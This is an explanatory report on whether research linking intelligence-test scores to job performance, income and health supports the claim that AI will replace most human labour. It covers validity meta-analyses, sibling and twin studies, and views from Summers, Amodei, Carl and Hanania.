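# Intelligence, life outcomes and the replacement of human labour by AI

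## The argument from human intelligence to the replacement of human labour

Psychologists have measured human intelligence with standardised tests for more than a century. People who score higher tend to do better at work, earn more, stay healthier and live longer. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or outdo people on many mental tasks. Some writers have concluded that if intelligence makes a worker valuable, employers will come to prefer the more intelligent machine, and most people will be left with no work that anyone will pay for. This report calls this the replacement argument. It uses evidence from psychology and epidemiology (the study of who falls ill and dies, and why) about the benefits of intelligence among people to reach an economic conclusion about the replacement of human labour.

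### Tests, IQ and correlation

An intelligence test is a fixed set of mental problems that an examiner gives to everyone in the same way. In *Hive Mind*, the economist Garett Jones describes the Wechsler, the most widely used comprehensive test, as closer to an interview than a written exam. It contains about a dozen smaller tests. The examiner asks why the seasons change, reads out numbers for the person to repeat, hands over wooden blocks to assemble, and times the person turning invented symbols into digits. Raven's Progressive Matrices is much simpler. The person sees a visual pattern with one corner missing and picks the piece that completes it.

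Such tests measure what is called cognitive ability, or measured intelligence. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, cite a standard definition, "a very general mental capability" that covers reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. They add that the tests miss many differences between people, and that general intelligence is "far from being all that matters".

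The number of right answers on a test means little unless one knows how other people did, so test makers convert it to an IQ, a score scaled so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation (SD) is 15 points. The SD is the usual measure of spread, and when scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average. If people of a certain age get 40 questions right on average, with an SD of 8, someone of that age with 48 right answers is one SD above the average and has an IQ of 115. Someone with 32 has an IQ of 85, and someone with 56 has an IQ of 130, which only about 2% of people exceed. An IQ gives a person's place among other people, not an amount like a weight in kilograms, so a person with an IQ of 130 does not have 30% more intelligence than a person with an IQ of 100.

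A correlation (r) expresses how closely two measures are related, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly); a minus sign means that one falls as the other rises. The heights of identical twins correlate at 0.9 or more. According to Jones, IQ in the teenage years correlates with IQ in middle age at between 0.6 and 0.8. Height and IQ correlate only weakly. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people two SDs above average on one (an IQ of 130) will average one SD above on the other (115). The square of the correlation, here 0.25, is the share of variation the two measures have in common.

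### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared the marks of pupils at a village school in Berkshire, England. Pupils who did well in French tended to do well in mathematics and to be better at telling musical notes apart. Researchers have found ever since that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Deary and colleagues describe John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 studies from the twentieth century. In every study the scores correlated positively, and a single common component, called the general factor or g, accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more.

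The correlations between tests can be used to calculate how much of the difference in people's scores a general factor accounts for. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* analysed four tests taken by about 27,000 members of a large British health study. The tests correlated with one another at between 0.30 and 0.41. Statistical software can estimate the single underlying score, or general factor, that best explains these correlations, and how strongly each test correlates with it. Ignoring sign, the values were 0.55 for completing visual patterns, 0.63 for swapping symbols for digits, 0.53 for verbal and numerical reasoning, and 0.79 for a timed task of joining numbers and letters in order. Squaring each value gives the share of the differences in that test's scores that the general factor accounts for. The squares are 0.30, 0.39, 0.28 and 0.63, and their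 average is 0.40, so the general factor accounts for 40% of the differences in scores across the four tests. The remaining 60% comes from skill at particular types of problem or particular tests, errors of measurement, and having a good or bad day.

Nobody knows what causes the general factor, g. Most psychologists treat it as a real attribute of a person that produces their performance on all the tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* contrasts this view with one in which g results from test performance. In the second view, g is like a decathlon score, which summarises performance in the ten events well enough but does not cause it.

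### What a correlation leaves open about one person

Even a correlation that psychologists call large gives little information about any particular individual. Gardner and Neufeld (2013), in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, calculated the chances for two measures that both follow a bell curve. If the measures correlate at 0.5, a person in the top half on the first has a 67% chance of being in the top half on the second, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.3 the figure is 59%, and at 0.1 it is 53%. The extremes are more predictable. At a correlation of 0.5, a person in the top tenth on one measure has a 32% chance of being in the top tenth on the other and a 65% chance of being in the top three tenths.

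*On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction* (Piaget-Rossel and Rousson, 2024) calculates how much knowing a person's test score narrows the range within which 95% of outcomes fall. The range shrinks by the fraction 1 − √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between score and outcome. A correlation of 0.3 narrows it by 5% and a correlation of 0.5 by 13%; halving it takes a correlation of 0.87. Without any other information, the 95% range for a person's IQ is about 71 to 129. If the person scored 130 on another test that correlates at 0.5 with the IQ test, the best guess rises to 115, but the range is still about 90 to 140.

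However, an employer who hires several hundred people who scored in the top half on such a test will get a better group than one who hires at random, even though many of the individual hires disappoint. Jones calls findings about IQ "true on average" in this sense, with about half of all people doing worse than their scores predict.

A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. As Gardner and Neufeld note, the first measure may influence the second, the second may influence the first, or something else may influence both. The replacement argument therefore has to establish the correlations and their cause in separate steps.

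### The five steps

Two terms come first. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out work of many steps by itself. A cognitive task is work that someone can do entirely with information, without being physically present. The argument then runs:

1. Among people, higher cognitive ability goes with better work, higher pay, better health and longer life.
2. The ability itself produces much of this, as opposed to family background or anything else that tends to accompany high scores.
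3. Greater capability in a machine carries over to its work in the same way.
4. Employers will choose the more capable agent for cognitive tasks if it costs no more.
5. People pushed out of cognitive work will find no other work that pays enough to live on.

The argument needs every step. Step 2 is needed because, if high scores only identified people who would have done well anyway, the pattern in step 1 would give no reason to expect a high-scoring machine to do well. Step 3 extends the claim from people to machines, and step 4 links a machine's greater capability to an employer's decision. Without step 5, the conclusion would only be that many people change jobs, which has happened before.

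None of the writers below states all five steps, so the argument is assembled from several of them. Deary and colleagues summarise the evidence linking ability among people to education, work, health and length of life. The correlations are moderate for work and smaller for survival. The economist Glenn Loury (2026) goes further, into step 2, claiming that differences in cognitive capacity "drive large differences in economic outcomes".

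The essayist Freddie deBoer argues that if g, the general factor of intelligence, is the ability to do raw intellectual processing, it will lose economic value once software does that processing. He thinks the jobs that rely most on g are the most likely to disappear, while work that depends on social, emotional and therapeutic skill should last longer. He calls all this "informed speculation" and makes an exception for the few people at the very top of their fields.

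*Yes, you're going to be replaced* (Noah Carl, 2025) compares AI with people. In one comparison, physicians who did not know which answers came from a machine preferred the AI's replies to patients' questions over another doctor's in 79% of cases. In another, the best AI system reviewed legal contracts as accurately as lawyers, and far faster and more cheaply. Carl, writing in January 2025, also noted that an AI system had just solved 25% of a set of research-level mathematics problems. In what is evidently his reply to a comment below the article, published in the magazine Aporia, he estimates that AI will be ready to replace people in most settings in five to ten years.

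The best-known statement of the conclusion comes from Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who was then on the board of the AI company OpenAI. He told a conference in March 2024 that AI could replace "almost all forms of human labor" over the next generation. *Larry Summers, now an OpenAI board member, thinks AI could replace…* (Daniel, 2024) also reports his qualifications. He did not expect a "productivity miracle" within three to five years, and he expected machines to make difficult diagnoses well before they replaced the nurse who holds a frightened patient's hand. Summers told GZERO Media that most sectors would feel less impact than many people fear over three years, and more over ten or fifteen.

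Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to joining steps 3, 4 and 5 in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He starts from the progress of AI models, not from IQ research. He argues that earlier machines covered a small part of what people can do, so displaced workers could move to similar work. AI, he argues, covers a wide range of mental abilities at once, so it will also be good at the new jobs that would normally appear, which makes it "a general labor substitute for humans". He adds that AI has been climbing from the level of weak workers towards that of strong ones. The people it displaces first may therefore be those of lower intellectual ability, who cannot easily retrain and could become an "unemployed or very-low-wage" underclass. Economists usually reply that even a less productive worker has something worth trading (comparative advantage),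 but Amodei doubts that this would keep wages up.

Loury shares this starting point but leaves open whether AI will substitute for human intelligence or complement it, making it more valuable. Eyeglasses made poor eyesight nearly irrelevant to getting a job, and AI might do the same for average reasoning. But AI tools may also help a good lawyer pull further ahead of other lawyers. Loury expects AI mostly to complement high-level thinking in the near to medium term, which would widen inequality.

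The political writer Richard Hanania names Summers and Carl and rejects their conclusion, writing that "there's no reason to worry about AI taking our jobs". Hanania does not dispute that AI is improving fast, but argues from the historical record. US unemployment showed no lasting rise between 1901 and 2021, and, in Hanania's view, people who wanted to restrict technology to save jobs have always been wrong in the long run.

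### Tasks, jobs and livelihoods

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "replace", which covers three different events. Task replacement means an AI system does a task that a person used to do. Job loss means fewer people are employed, in an occupation or in the whole economy, than would have been otherwise. Full replacement means most people can no longer earn a living by selling their work.

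Farming shows how machines can replace tasks without reducing the number of jobs. In the eighteenth century, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, agriculture employed 80% to 90% of US workers. Then seed drills and threshing machines took over whole parts of the work. According to Amodei, this at first raised farmers' wages and perhaps even their number, because each farmer could spend the whole day on the remaining tasks. Suppose that machines do nine tenths of the work on a hundred farms with one farmer each, so that every farmer can produce ten times as much. If customers want ten times as much food, all hundred farmers keep their jobs even though machines have replaced most of their tasks. If customers want only twice as much, twenty farmers are enough.

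Demand for food eventually stopped keeping up with farm productivity, and tractors and combine harvesters came to do nearly all the work. Agriculture's share of employment in the United States and Europe fell to a low single-digit percentage. Farming lost an enormous number of jobs, but machines did not replace human labour as a whole, because people found work in factories and later in offices, and wages rose with the economy.

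Forecasts about AI are easier to compare once we identify which of these events each one concerns. The forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, was about tasks. According to the writer Cal Newport, Suleyman predicted in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on "most if not all professional tasks" within twelve to eighteen months. Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years was about job loss, but Newport notes that Amodei has more recently spoken of AI replacing large parts of existing jobs. Fortune (2026) connects this with Amdahl's law, a principle of computer science by which the slowest component limits the speed of the whole system. By this reasoning, if AI does most of a job, the part that still needs a person limits how fast the job gets done. Summers's phrase about "almost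 all forms of human labor" is the hardest to classify. It could describe task replacement across nearly the whole economy, and it amounts to full replacement only if the people affected then cannot find other work that pays enough to live on.

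## How closely test scores go with job performance and pay

The replacement argument starts from the claim that people who score higher on intelligence tests do better at work and earn more. Psychologists have examined the link with job performance mainly by studying hiring. They test workers or applicants, collect supervisors' ratings of their job performance, and calculate the correlation between scores and ratings, called the test's validity. A meta-analysis averages the results of many such studies.

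For two decades the usual estimate of the correlation between cognitive test scores and job performance was 0.51, which the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed twentieth-century studies and reduced the estimate to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 workers, and estimates 0.22. The first drop comes mostly from a disagreement about how to adjust the raw correlations, and the second mostly from smaller raw correlations in the newer studies.

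### How a correlation of 0.28 became 0.51

Schmidt and Hunter's figure comes from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests that the US Employment Service used to match jobseekers with suitable work. The Service ran more than 700 studies over several decades. Most of them tested people who already held the job and compared their scores with supervisors' ratings. Hunter sorted the jobs into five levels of complexity, and at the middle level the average correlation was 0.28 before he applied two corrections.

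One correction allows for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and Hunter put the reliability of a rating at 0.60, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Random error in the ratings lowers the observed correlation, so the standard correction is to divide that correlation by the square root of the reliability, which gives 0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36. This estimates how well the test would predict performance if performance could be measured without error. Both sides of the dispute accept this step.

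The other correction is for range restriction. If an employer turns away low scorers, the workers it hires have similar scores, and a test seems to predict little among them, just as height seems to matter little among professional basketball players. To correct for this, researchers calculate U, the SD of scores among applicants divided by the SD among people in the job. If the uncorrected correlation is r, the usual formula for the corrected correlation is rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)). Hunter had no data on applicants, so he used the whole workforce instead and got a U of 1.5. With r = 0.36, the formula gives 0.50, close to the 0.51 he reported.

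Sackett and colleagues reject this last step. In the Employment Service's studies, employers never saw the test scores, so hiring could narrow the range of scores only indirectly, through whatever employers did use, such as interviews. Interview results might correlate with test scores at 0.5, which is about the highest correlation Sackett and colleagues found between two different hiring methods. If an employer then hired the half of applicants who interviewed best, the SD of test scores would be only about 8% lower among the people hired than among all applicants. It would be 40% lower if the employer had picked the top half on the test itself. For the ratio to reach 1.5, whatever employers used would have to correlate with the test at 0.8 or more, which Sackett and colleagues consider implausible.

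They therefore left the correction out. For the American studies, now covering all jobs, the correlation was 0.32 in the older studies and 0.27 in the newer ones. A European meta-analysis gave 0.40 and a British one 0.28, and the average, weighted by the number of workers, was 0.31. As a check, they applied a small correction for indirect restriction, which raised the average to 0.34, or to 0.36 if ratings are somewhat less reliable than Hunter assumed.

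Defenders of the old figure answer that workers' scores within each job really did vary less, whatever the reason. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, point out that the test's manual gives the SD for every sample and that Hunter used those numbers. Hiring is only one cause of the narrower range, because poor performers also leave, the best are promoted, and people drift towards jobs that suit them. Ones and Viswesvaran grant that the whole workforce may be too broad a comparison, since people who apply for the same job resemble one another, but they cite evidence that applicants' scores spread only about 10% less than everyone's. With the ratio lowered from 1.5 to 1.35 to allow for this, the formula turns 0.36 into 0.46.

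*Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, by Cucina and Hayes, compares two kinds of study of clerical jobs. Studies that tested applicants and followed them up found an average uncorrected correlation of 0.23, and studies that tested existing employees found 0.21. If range restriction seriously affected only the studies of applicants, those studies should have found the lower correlation.

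Sackett, Zhang and colleagues had already addressed part of this in the 2023 article that both pairs of defenders were responding to. Replying to earlier critics, they accepted that range restriction can be large among existing employees, but only if employers hired them very selectively and by a method that closely resembled the test. They doubt that the typical study met these conditions.

The dispute is partly about which group of people the figure should describe. Hunter's correction estimates how well the test would predict performance if workers were drawn at random from the whole workforce. Cucina and Hayes note that this made some sense for a public service advising jobseekers of all kinds. Sackett and colleagues estimate how well the test predicts performance among the people who actually apply for a given job, which is what an employer needs to know. The replacement argument is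 about what ability contributes to work in general, so 0.31 may be too low for this purpose.

### Why the newer figure is lower

The uncorrected correlation between test scores and job performance across all jobs was 0.25 in the Employment Service's older studies and 0.21 in its newer ones. In this century's studies it is 0.16. Statistical corrections can't explain this decline, because none were applied to these figures.

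Sackett and colleagues suggest that work has changed. Most of the older data came from factory jobs, where supervisors could judge people by how much they produced and how well. Ratings now depend more on teamwork and helpfulness, which are less closely related to cognitive ability.

The defenders doubt this. Cucina and Hayes argue that the correlation should have risen, because validity is higher in more complex jobs and jobs have been getting more complex. Ones and Viswesvaran also see an inconsistency. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 covered only jobs of medium complexity, whereas Sackett and colleagues included simpler manufacturing jobs in their average and then blamed manufacturing for the difference between the old and new figures. (Sackett and colleagues had included every kind of job because the averages for other hiring methods do so too.) Ones and Viswesvaran also suspect, without giving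 data, that the newer studies are unrepresentative. By 2000 most specialists took the value of ability tests for granted, so researchers may have published mainly surprising results, or studies meant to show off a new kind of test.

Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity Coefficients*, offer an explanation for why correlations could fall even as jobs became more complex. They compared 649 correlations between test scores and performance from four periods and found that applicants for the same occupation had become more alike in their test scores, which they attribute to the spread of higher education. Employers who ask for a degree have already selected indirectly for ability, so a test given afterwards predicts less. The share of differences in performance that ability accounted for ranged from 42.3%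 in the old corrected data to 2.6% in recent data (correlations of about 0.65 and 0.16). If they are right, ability may matter as much to the work as before, while the differences in ability among applicants for any one job have shrunk.

### Ratings and hands-on tests

All these figures rely on supervisors' ratings to measure job performance. Cucina and Hayes think this is a serious mistake, because a supervisor may not see how much an employee knows about the job. They report that ratings correlate at only 0.20 with scores on simulated work tasks, or 0.35 after correction, so the two are very unlikely to measure the same thing.

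Ability predicts performance on the simulated and practical tasks much better than it predicts ratings. In one set of studies that Hunter collected, it correlated at 0.27 with ratings and at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which people carry out parts of their job under observation. Cucina and Hayes corrected both figures for unreliable measurement but not for range restriction, so the disputed correction for range restriction does not explain the difference. The gap was larger in US Army research, where ability correlated at 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers and at 0.65 with a measure of general soldiering skill, after correction for range restriction. However, that measure included written tests of job knowledge, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on others.

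Sackett and colleagues distinguish between what people can do and what they usually do. A soldier who has to mend a broken radio while an observer checks each step will probably make a full effort for those few minutes. A rating covers months of ordinary work, in which effort counts for more. On this view, the hands-on tests accurately measure maximum performance, but most employers pay for typical performance. Cucina and Hayes are not convinced that soldiers in a research project were all trying their hardest. They note that personality tests predicted the Army's skill scores (about 0.25) better than they predicted its ratings (0.18), which would be odd if the skill tests had removed differences in effort.

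Both sides agree that ability predicts how well people learn. Sackett and colleagues still call it the best available predictor where training is long and expensive, though nobody had yet revisited the old estimates for training in light of their criticism. Cucina and Hayes cite a correlation of 0.55 between ability and results at ten US Navy training schools, which taught about 26,000 people. The evidence is therefore strongest for learning a job and doing it under observation, and weaker for a supervisor's opinion of someone's work over a year.

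### What the figures mean for two applicants

If an employer picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher score, the chance of hiring the better worker is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the test's validity and the angle is in radians. If the test has no validity, the chance is 50%. The formula assumes that scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution, which means that both have bell curves and that the relationship between them is equally strong at every level.

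The formula comes from geometry. Each pair of applicants can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. One line through the centre separates the pairs in which the first applicant scored higher from the rest, and another separates the pairs in which the first applicant is the better worker from the rest. The cosine of the angle between the lines is r. The higher scorer is the worse worker when the point falls in either of the two wedges between the lines, so the chance of picking the wrong person is the angle divided by 180 degrees. At a validity of 0.31 the angle is 72 degrees and that chance is 40%, which leaves a 60% chance of picking the better worker.

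The table applies the same assumptions to all three estimates. It also shows the results if the two applicants are 30 IQ points apart, and how much better than the average applicant the typical hire would perform if the employer hired only the top-scoring tenth.

| Estimate | Validity | Higher scorer is the better worker | Same, if 30 IQ points apart | Average performance of the top-scoring tenth |
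|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, medium-complexity jobs | 0.51 | 67% | 80% | 0.90 SD above average |
| Sackett and colleagues, twentieth-century studies | 0.31 | 60% | 68% | 0.54 SD above average |
| Studies from this century | 0.22 | 57% | 63% | 0.39 SD above average |

Even on the lowest estimate, a gain of 0.39 SD is worth having across many hires, but for a choice between two people the test is only slightly better than a coin toss. These figures refer to true performance. If performance is judged by a single supervisor's rating, the uncorrected correlation of 0.16 applies, and the higher scorer has a 55% chance of getting the better rating.

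Validity also varies a good deal from one setting to another. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.31 with an SD of 0.14, so about one setting in ten has a validity below 0.13 and about one in ten above 0.49. Some of this variation may come from differences between jobs and in how the studies measured performance.

Ability tests now rank lower among hiring methods as well. In the 2021 estimates, structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, have the highest average validity, at 0.42. Job knowledge tests average 0.40, work samples 0.33 and years of experience 0.07. Sackett and colleagues found that leaving the ability test out of a combination of six common methods lowered the combination's validity from 0.61 to 0.56, compared with a drop from 0.66 to 0.46 under the older estimates. Cucina and Hayes object that an employer who replaces ability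 tests with job knowledge tests is still selecting for ability, since the two correlate at about 0.50.

### Education, occupation and income

Ability might affect how long people stay in education, what occupation they enter and how much they earn, as well as how well they do a particular job. The sociologist Tarmo Strenze's *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2015) includes a meta-analysis of these links that he first published in 2007. He used only longitudinal studies, which tested people when they were young and recorded their success at least three years later, so that adult success could not have raised the scores. He left out samples with a narrow range, such as the employees of one firm, and corrected the rest only for measurement error. Most of the data came from the United States.

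Scores correlated at 0.56 with education, 0.43 with occupational status and 0.20 with income. In the best-suited studies, which tested people before the age of 19 and measured success after 29, the correlations were 0.56, 0.45 and 0.23. By the formula above, the higher scorer of two people has about a 69% chance of getting more education, a 65% chance of having the higher-status occupation and a 57% chance of earning more. Incomes are not normally distributed, but the formula depends only on which income is higher, so it works as long as some rescaling, such as taking logarithms, makes the distribution roughly normal.

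Strenze also asked whether a test score is a better predictor than someone's family background or school record. The table gives the corrected correlations from all the studies he analysed. Parental status combines the parents' education, occupation and material wealth.

| Known about the person in youth | Education | Occupation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence test score | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
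| Parental status | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Parental income | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| School grades | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The test score ranks first or ties for first in every column, but its lead over parental status is small. Strenze compared the two within the samples that had both measures. For occupation, 7 of 14 samples showed a clear difference, and all 7 favoured the test. For education, 11 samples showed a clear difference, and 8 favoured the test. For income, only 5 samples showed a clear difference, and 3 favoured parental status. Strenze concludes that intelligence is one of the central influences on success, but that the evidence does not support writers who treat either intelligence or family background as the only influence that matters. He also found no consistent rise or fall in the correlations between 1929 and 2003, contrary to a well-known claim that success increasingly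 depended on ability.

Income is hard to predict. Of the predictors that Strenze lists from various meta-analyses, education has the strongest correlation with income, at 0.29. Conscientiousness, the personality trait of being careful and hard-working, has a correlation of 0.07. Test scores have a correlation of 0.23, which means that they share about 5% of their variation with income. By Piaget-Rossel and Rousson's formula, knowing a person's score narrows the likely range of their income by less than 3%.

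Other estimates are somewhat higher. The economist Jay Zagorsky found a correlation of 0.30 between test scores and income among Americans. In *More than General Intelligence*, Edwards and DeYoung (2026) averaged people's incomes over all the years that two large American surveys interviewed them. The general factor, g, correlated with this average at 0.34 in a cohort aged 14 to 22 in 1979, and at 0.28 in a cohort about a generation younger. Averaging over many years smooths out good and bad years, which probably explains part of the difference from Strenze's figure.

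### Age and specific abilities

Intelligence test scores are almost uncorrelated with pay among people in their early twenties. In Strenze's data, the correlation with income was 0.01 at ages 20 to 24, 0.20 at 25 to 29, 0.27 at 30 to 34 and 0.31 at 35 to 39. After 40 it was between 0.23 and 0.25. The correlation with occupation rose from 0.35 to 0.44 during the twenties and changed little afterwards.

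Edwards and DeYoung found a similar pattern when they followed the same people from year to year. In the younger cohort, 21- and 22-year-olds with higher scores earned slightly less. Stewart-Williams suggests in *Why Two People with the Same IQ Can End Up Living Very Different Lives* that many of them were still studying or trying out different jobs. A study that measures income too early will therefore find little or no link with ability.

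Two people with the same overall score can have different strengths. Edwards and DeYoung studied whether these matter using ten subtests from the US military's entrance exam, covering subjects from arithmetic and vocabulary to electronics and car repair. After removing g, they identified three more specific abilities: technical ability, mental speed, and being better at mathematics than at words. Together these were between 30% and 57% as strongly correlated with education, income and occupational status as g was. Squaring the correlations gives shares of variation, and by that measure the specific abilities account for between 9% and about a third as much as g. Psychologists had long believed that such strengths made little difference to success once one knew a person's g.

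In both cohorts, people with more technical ability tended to have less education and lower-status occupations. They also tended to earn more in their early twenties, but this advantage later disappeared or reversed. Stewart-Williams interprets this as the pattern for people who leave school for a trade and start earning before their classmates. Over their whole careers, men with more technical ability earned slightly more, while women with more technical ability earned less.

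The other results were less stable. Mental speed correlated 0.20 with income in the older cohort and 0.01 in the younger one. Edwards and DeYoung warn that the tests may not have measured quite the same abilities in both. Knowledge of cars and electronics may also reflect interests as much as ability. Specific abilities mattered in both cohorts, but it remains unclear which ones matter apart from the technical one.

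### Whether the link fades at the top

A correlation summarises a relationship in one number and does not show its shape. Researchers examined how ability in youth was related to later outcomes, including education, occupation and health, in four representative cohorts in the United States and Britain, 48,558 people in all, with data going back to 1957. Higher ability went with better results for most of the outcomes, and the relationships were either close to a straight line or practically absent. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained on average only an extra 0.1% of the differences between people. There was no threshold above which higher scores stopped being an advantage, although many people believe that intelligence beyond an IQ of about 120 makes no difference or does harm.

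A Swedish study seems to contradict this. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on the compulsory military test. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one SD above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Linköping University (2023), where one of the researchers works, the top 1% earned twice as much as the next 2%.

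Both results can be true, because the four cohorts show the average outcome of people at each level of ability, while the Swedish data show the average ability of people at each wage.

Average pay can rise steadily with ability even if average ability stops rising with pay among the highest earners. Suppose there are three equally large groups of men with low, middling and high ability. In the low group 10% get a good job that pays €60,000, compared with 20% in the middle group and 30% in the high group, and everyone else earns €30,000. Luck then doubles the pay of one in ten men with good jobs to €120,000, whatever their ability. The average wage is €33,600 in the low group, €37,200 in the middle group and €40,800 in the high group, so each step up in ability brings the same gain. Average ability is higher among men on €60,000 than among men on €30,000, but it is no higher among men on €120,000,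 because only luck separates them from the men on €60,000.

The Swedish plateau is also only a small departure from a straight-line relationship between scores and pay. If scores and wages followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.4, the top 1% of earners would average about 1.1 SD above the mean in ability, close to what Keuschnigg and colleagues found. The next 2% would average about 0.8 SD above the mean, or about 4 IQ points below the top 1%. In Sweden, the top 1% had no such lead. Surveys often miss the highest incomes, which is one reason researchers had not noticed the plateau before.

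A ceiling on the test could produce part of such a plateau. If the hardest questions were too easy for the ablest men, very able and exceptionally able men would get the same score, and the test would understate any real difference between the top groups. But about one man in six scores more than one SD above the mean, so a group average at that level leaves plenty of room for higher scores. A ceiling would also normally narrow the gap between two groups without reversing their order, so it is unlikely to explain why the top 1% scored lower.

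Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected a plateau because some sociological theories hold that, among people who are already successful, family background and the tendency of early success to lead to more success matter more than ability. They found a similar but weaker plateau for occupational prestige. Linköping University reports that differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to differences in test scores.

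## Whether ability itself raises pay

The second step of the replacement argument is that ability itself produces much of high scorers' advantage. There are several rival explanations for their higher pay. One is that well-off parents can buy their children a good education and introduce them to employers, and these children also tend to score higher on tests. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, scores on tests of acquired knowledge rose by 0.26 SD for each SD of parental education and by 0.22 SD for each SD of family income.

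Schooling might also raise both scores and pay. The psychologist Stephen Ceci and a co-author reviewed the evidence and concluded that schooling and intelligence each increase the other, and that changes in either affect income. They accept that critics can fault any single study for being correlational, but find the studies convincing together. Personality could affect both scores and pay too, because persistent and careful people may try harder on tests and at work. Or ability might raise pay only by helping people stay longer in education.

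### Comparing brothers and sisters

Siblings usually grow up with the same parents, home and neighbourhood, so these cannot explain why one earns more than the other. If the sibling with the higher intelligence test score also tends to earn more, family background does not fully explain the link between scores and pay.

Hegelund, Flensborg-Madsen and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of familial factors*, studied 364,193 Danish men who each had at least one full brother. The men took a draft-board intelligence test at 18, and the researchers looked up their income at 30. Family factors that brothers share accounted for an appreciable part of the link between IQ and success. But once the ordinary analysis adjusted for other measured characteristics, its results differed clearly from the comparison of brothers only for school grades, not for income. Because the link with pay is still growing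 at 30, the study probably understates how much ability matters over a career.

In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray claimed that IQ had a large effect on success independent of parents' social position, which they measured by the parents' education, occupation and income. Korenman and Winship (1995), in *A Reanalysis of The Bell Curve*, objected that this index missed important things, such as growing up with a single parent. Using sibling comparisons and other methods, they concluded that family background matters at least as much as IQ, and perhaps more. Murray (2002), in *IQ and Income Inequality in a Sample of Sibling Pairs*, defended his book by quoting a later version of their analysis, in which the sibling estimates for test scores were "remarkably similar" to the ordinary ones. The two claims are compatible, because comparing siblings accounts for everything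 they share. This made family background look more important than the index had suggested, but only slightly reduced the estimated effect of test scores.

Edwards and DeYoung split each person's test scores into the family's average and the person's distance from it. Their older American cohort included 1,417 pairs of siblings and 614 larger families. Every link between ability and success in the whole sample also appeared between siblings. When they measured ability with weighted sums of the test scores, the effect on occupational status was 0.53 between families and 0.40 between siblings, so about three quarters of it remained. The gap was wider when they used a statistically estimated general factor, g, which seemed about twice as strongly related to success between families as between siblings. But an estimated factor has no fixed unit, as the weighted sums do, so the wider gap may only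 mean that families differ more in ability than siblings do. Edwards and DeYoung couldn't repeat the analysis in the younger cohort because the software failed to find a solution.

Siblings still differ in many ways besides ability, including personality and many of their genes. According to *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, a study of men's criminal convictions, comparing full siblings is usually interpreted as removing all the influence of their shared environment but only half that of genes, and even this may not be completely accurate.

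Identical twins allow a stricter comparison because they share their genes as well. The economists Lindqvist and Vestman (2010) compared 701 pairs of twins in the *Web Appendix* to their study of Swedish conscripts. A given difference in cognitive score went with a difference in annual earnings of 14,829 kronor between fraternal twins, but only 6,796 kronor between identical twins.

The drop may occur because genes that raise test scores also raise pay by some other route, in which case comparisons of ordinary siblings exaggerate the effect of ability. Or it may come from measurement error. Identical twins' scores are so similar (a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.50 for fraternal twins) that much of any gap between them comes from one twin having a good or bad day when tested. If the true effect is the same for both kinds of twin, as Lindqvist and Vestman assume, about two thirds of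 the score gap between identical twins is noise, which would account for the whole drop.

But the assumption rules out the genetic explanation from the start. The same method also implies that about 98% of the gap between identical twins in the psychologists' ratings of their character is noise, which is hard to believe. Lindqvist and Vestman themselves warn that the twin estimates do not show cause and effect, since twins who differ in ability probably differ in other things that affect earnings.

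Researchers can also approach the question through DNA, by adding up the many genetic variants associated with high test scores into a single genetic score for each person. Children inherit their parents' variants by chance, so differences in this score between siblings are close to a natural experiment. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, which included 792 siblings from 392 families, the genetic score had an effect of 0.08 on tests of acquired knowledge when siblings were compared, about half its effect between families. Much of the apparent genetic effect on test scores therefore comes from differences between families. The study did not measure earnings, so it does not settle how far genes explain the link between ability and pay.

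### How much of the effect runs through schooling

The sociologist Robert Hauser argued in *Causes and Consequences of Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Course* (2010) that IQ affects economic success almost entirely through education. He concluded that among people with equal schooling, IQ has little influence on job performance, occupational standing, earnings or wealth. His earlier paper *Mental Ability and the Sources of Occupational Success* (1998) made the weaker claim that ability plays a significant role, though not the key one. His conclusion about job performance is hard to reconcile with the hiring studies, in which tests predict performance even among people doing the same job, many of whom have similar schooling.

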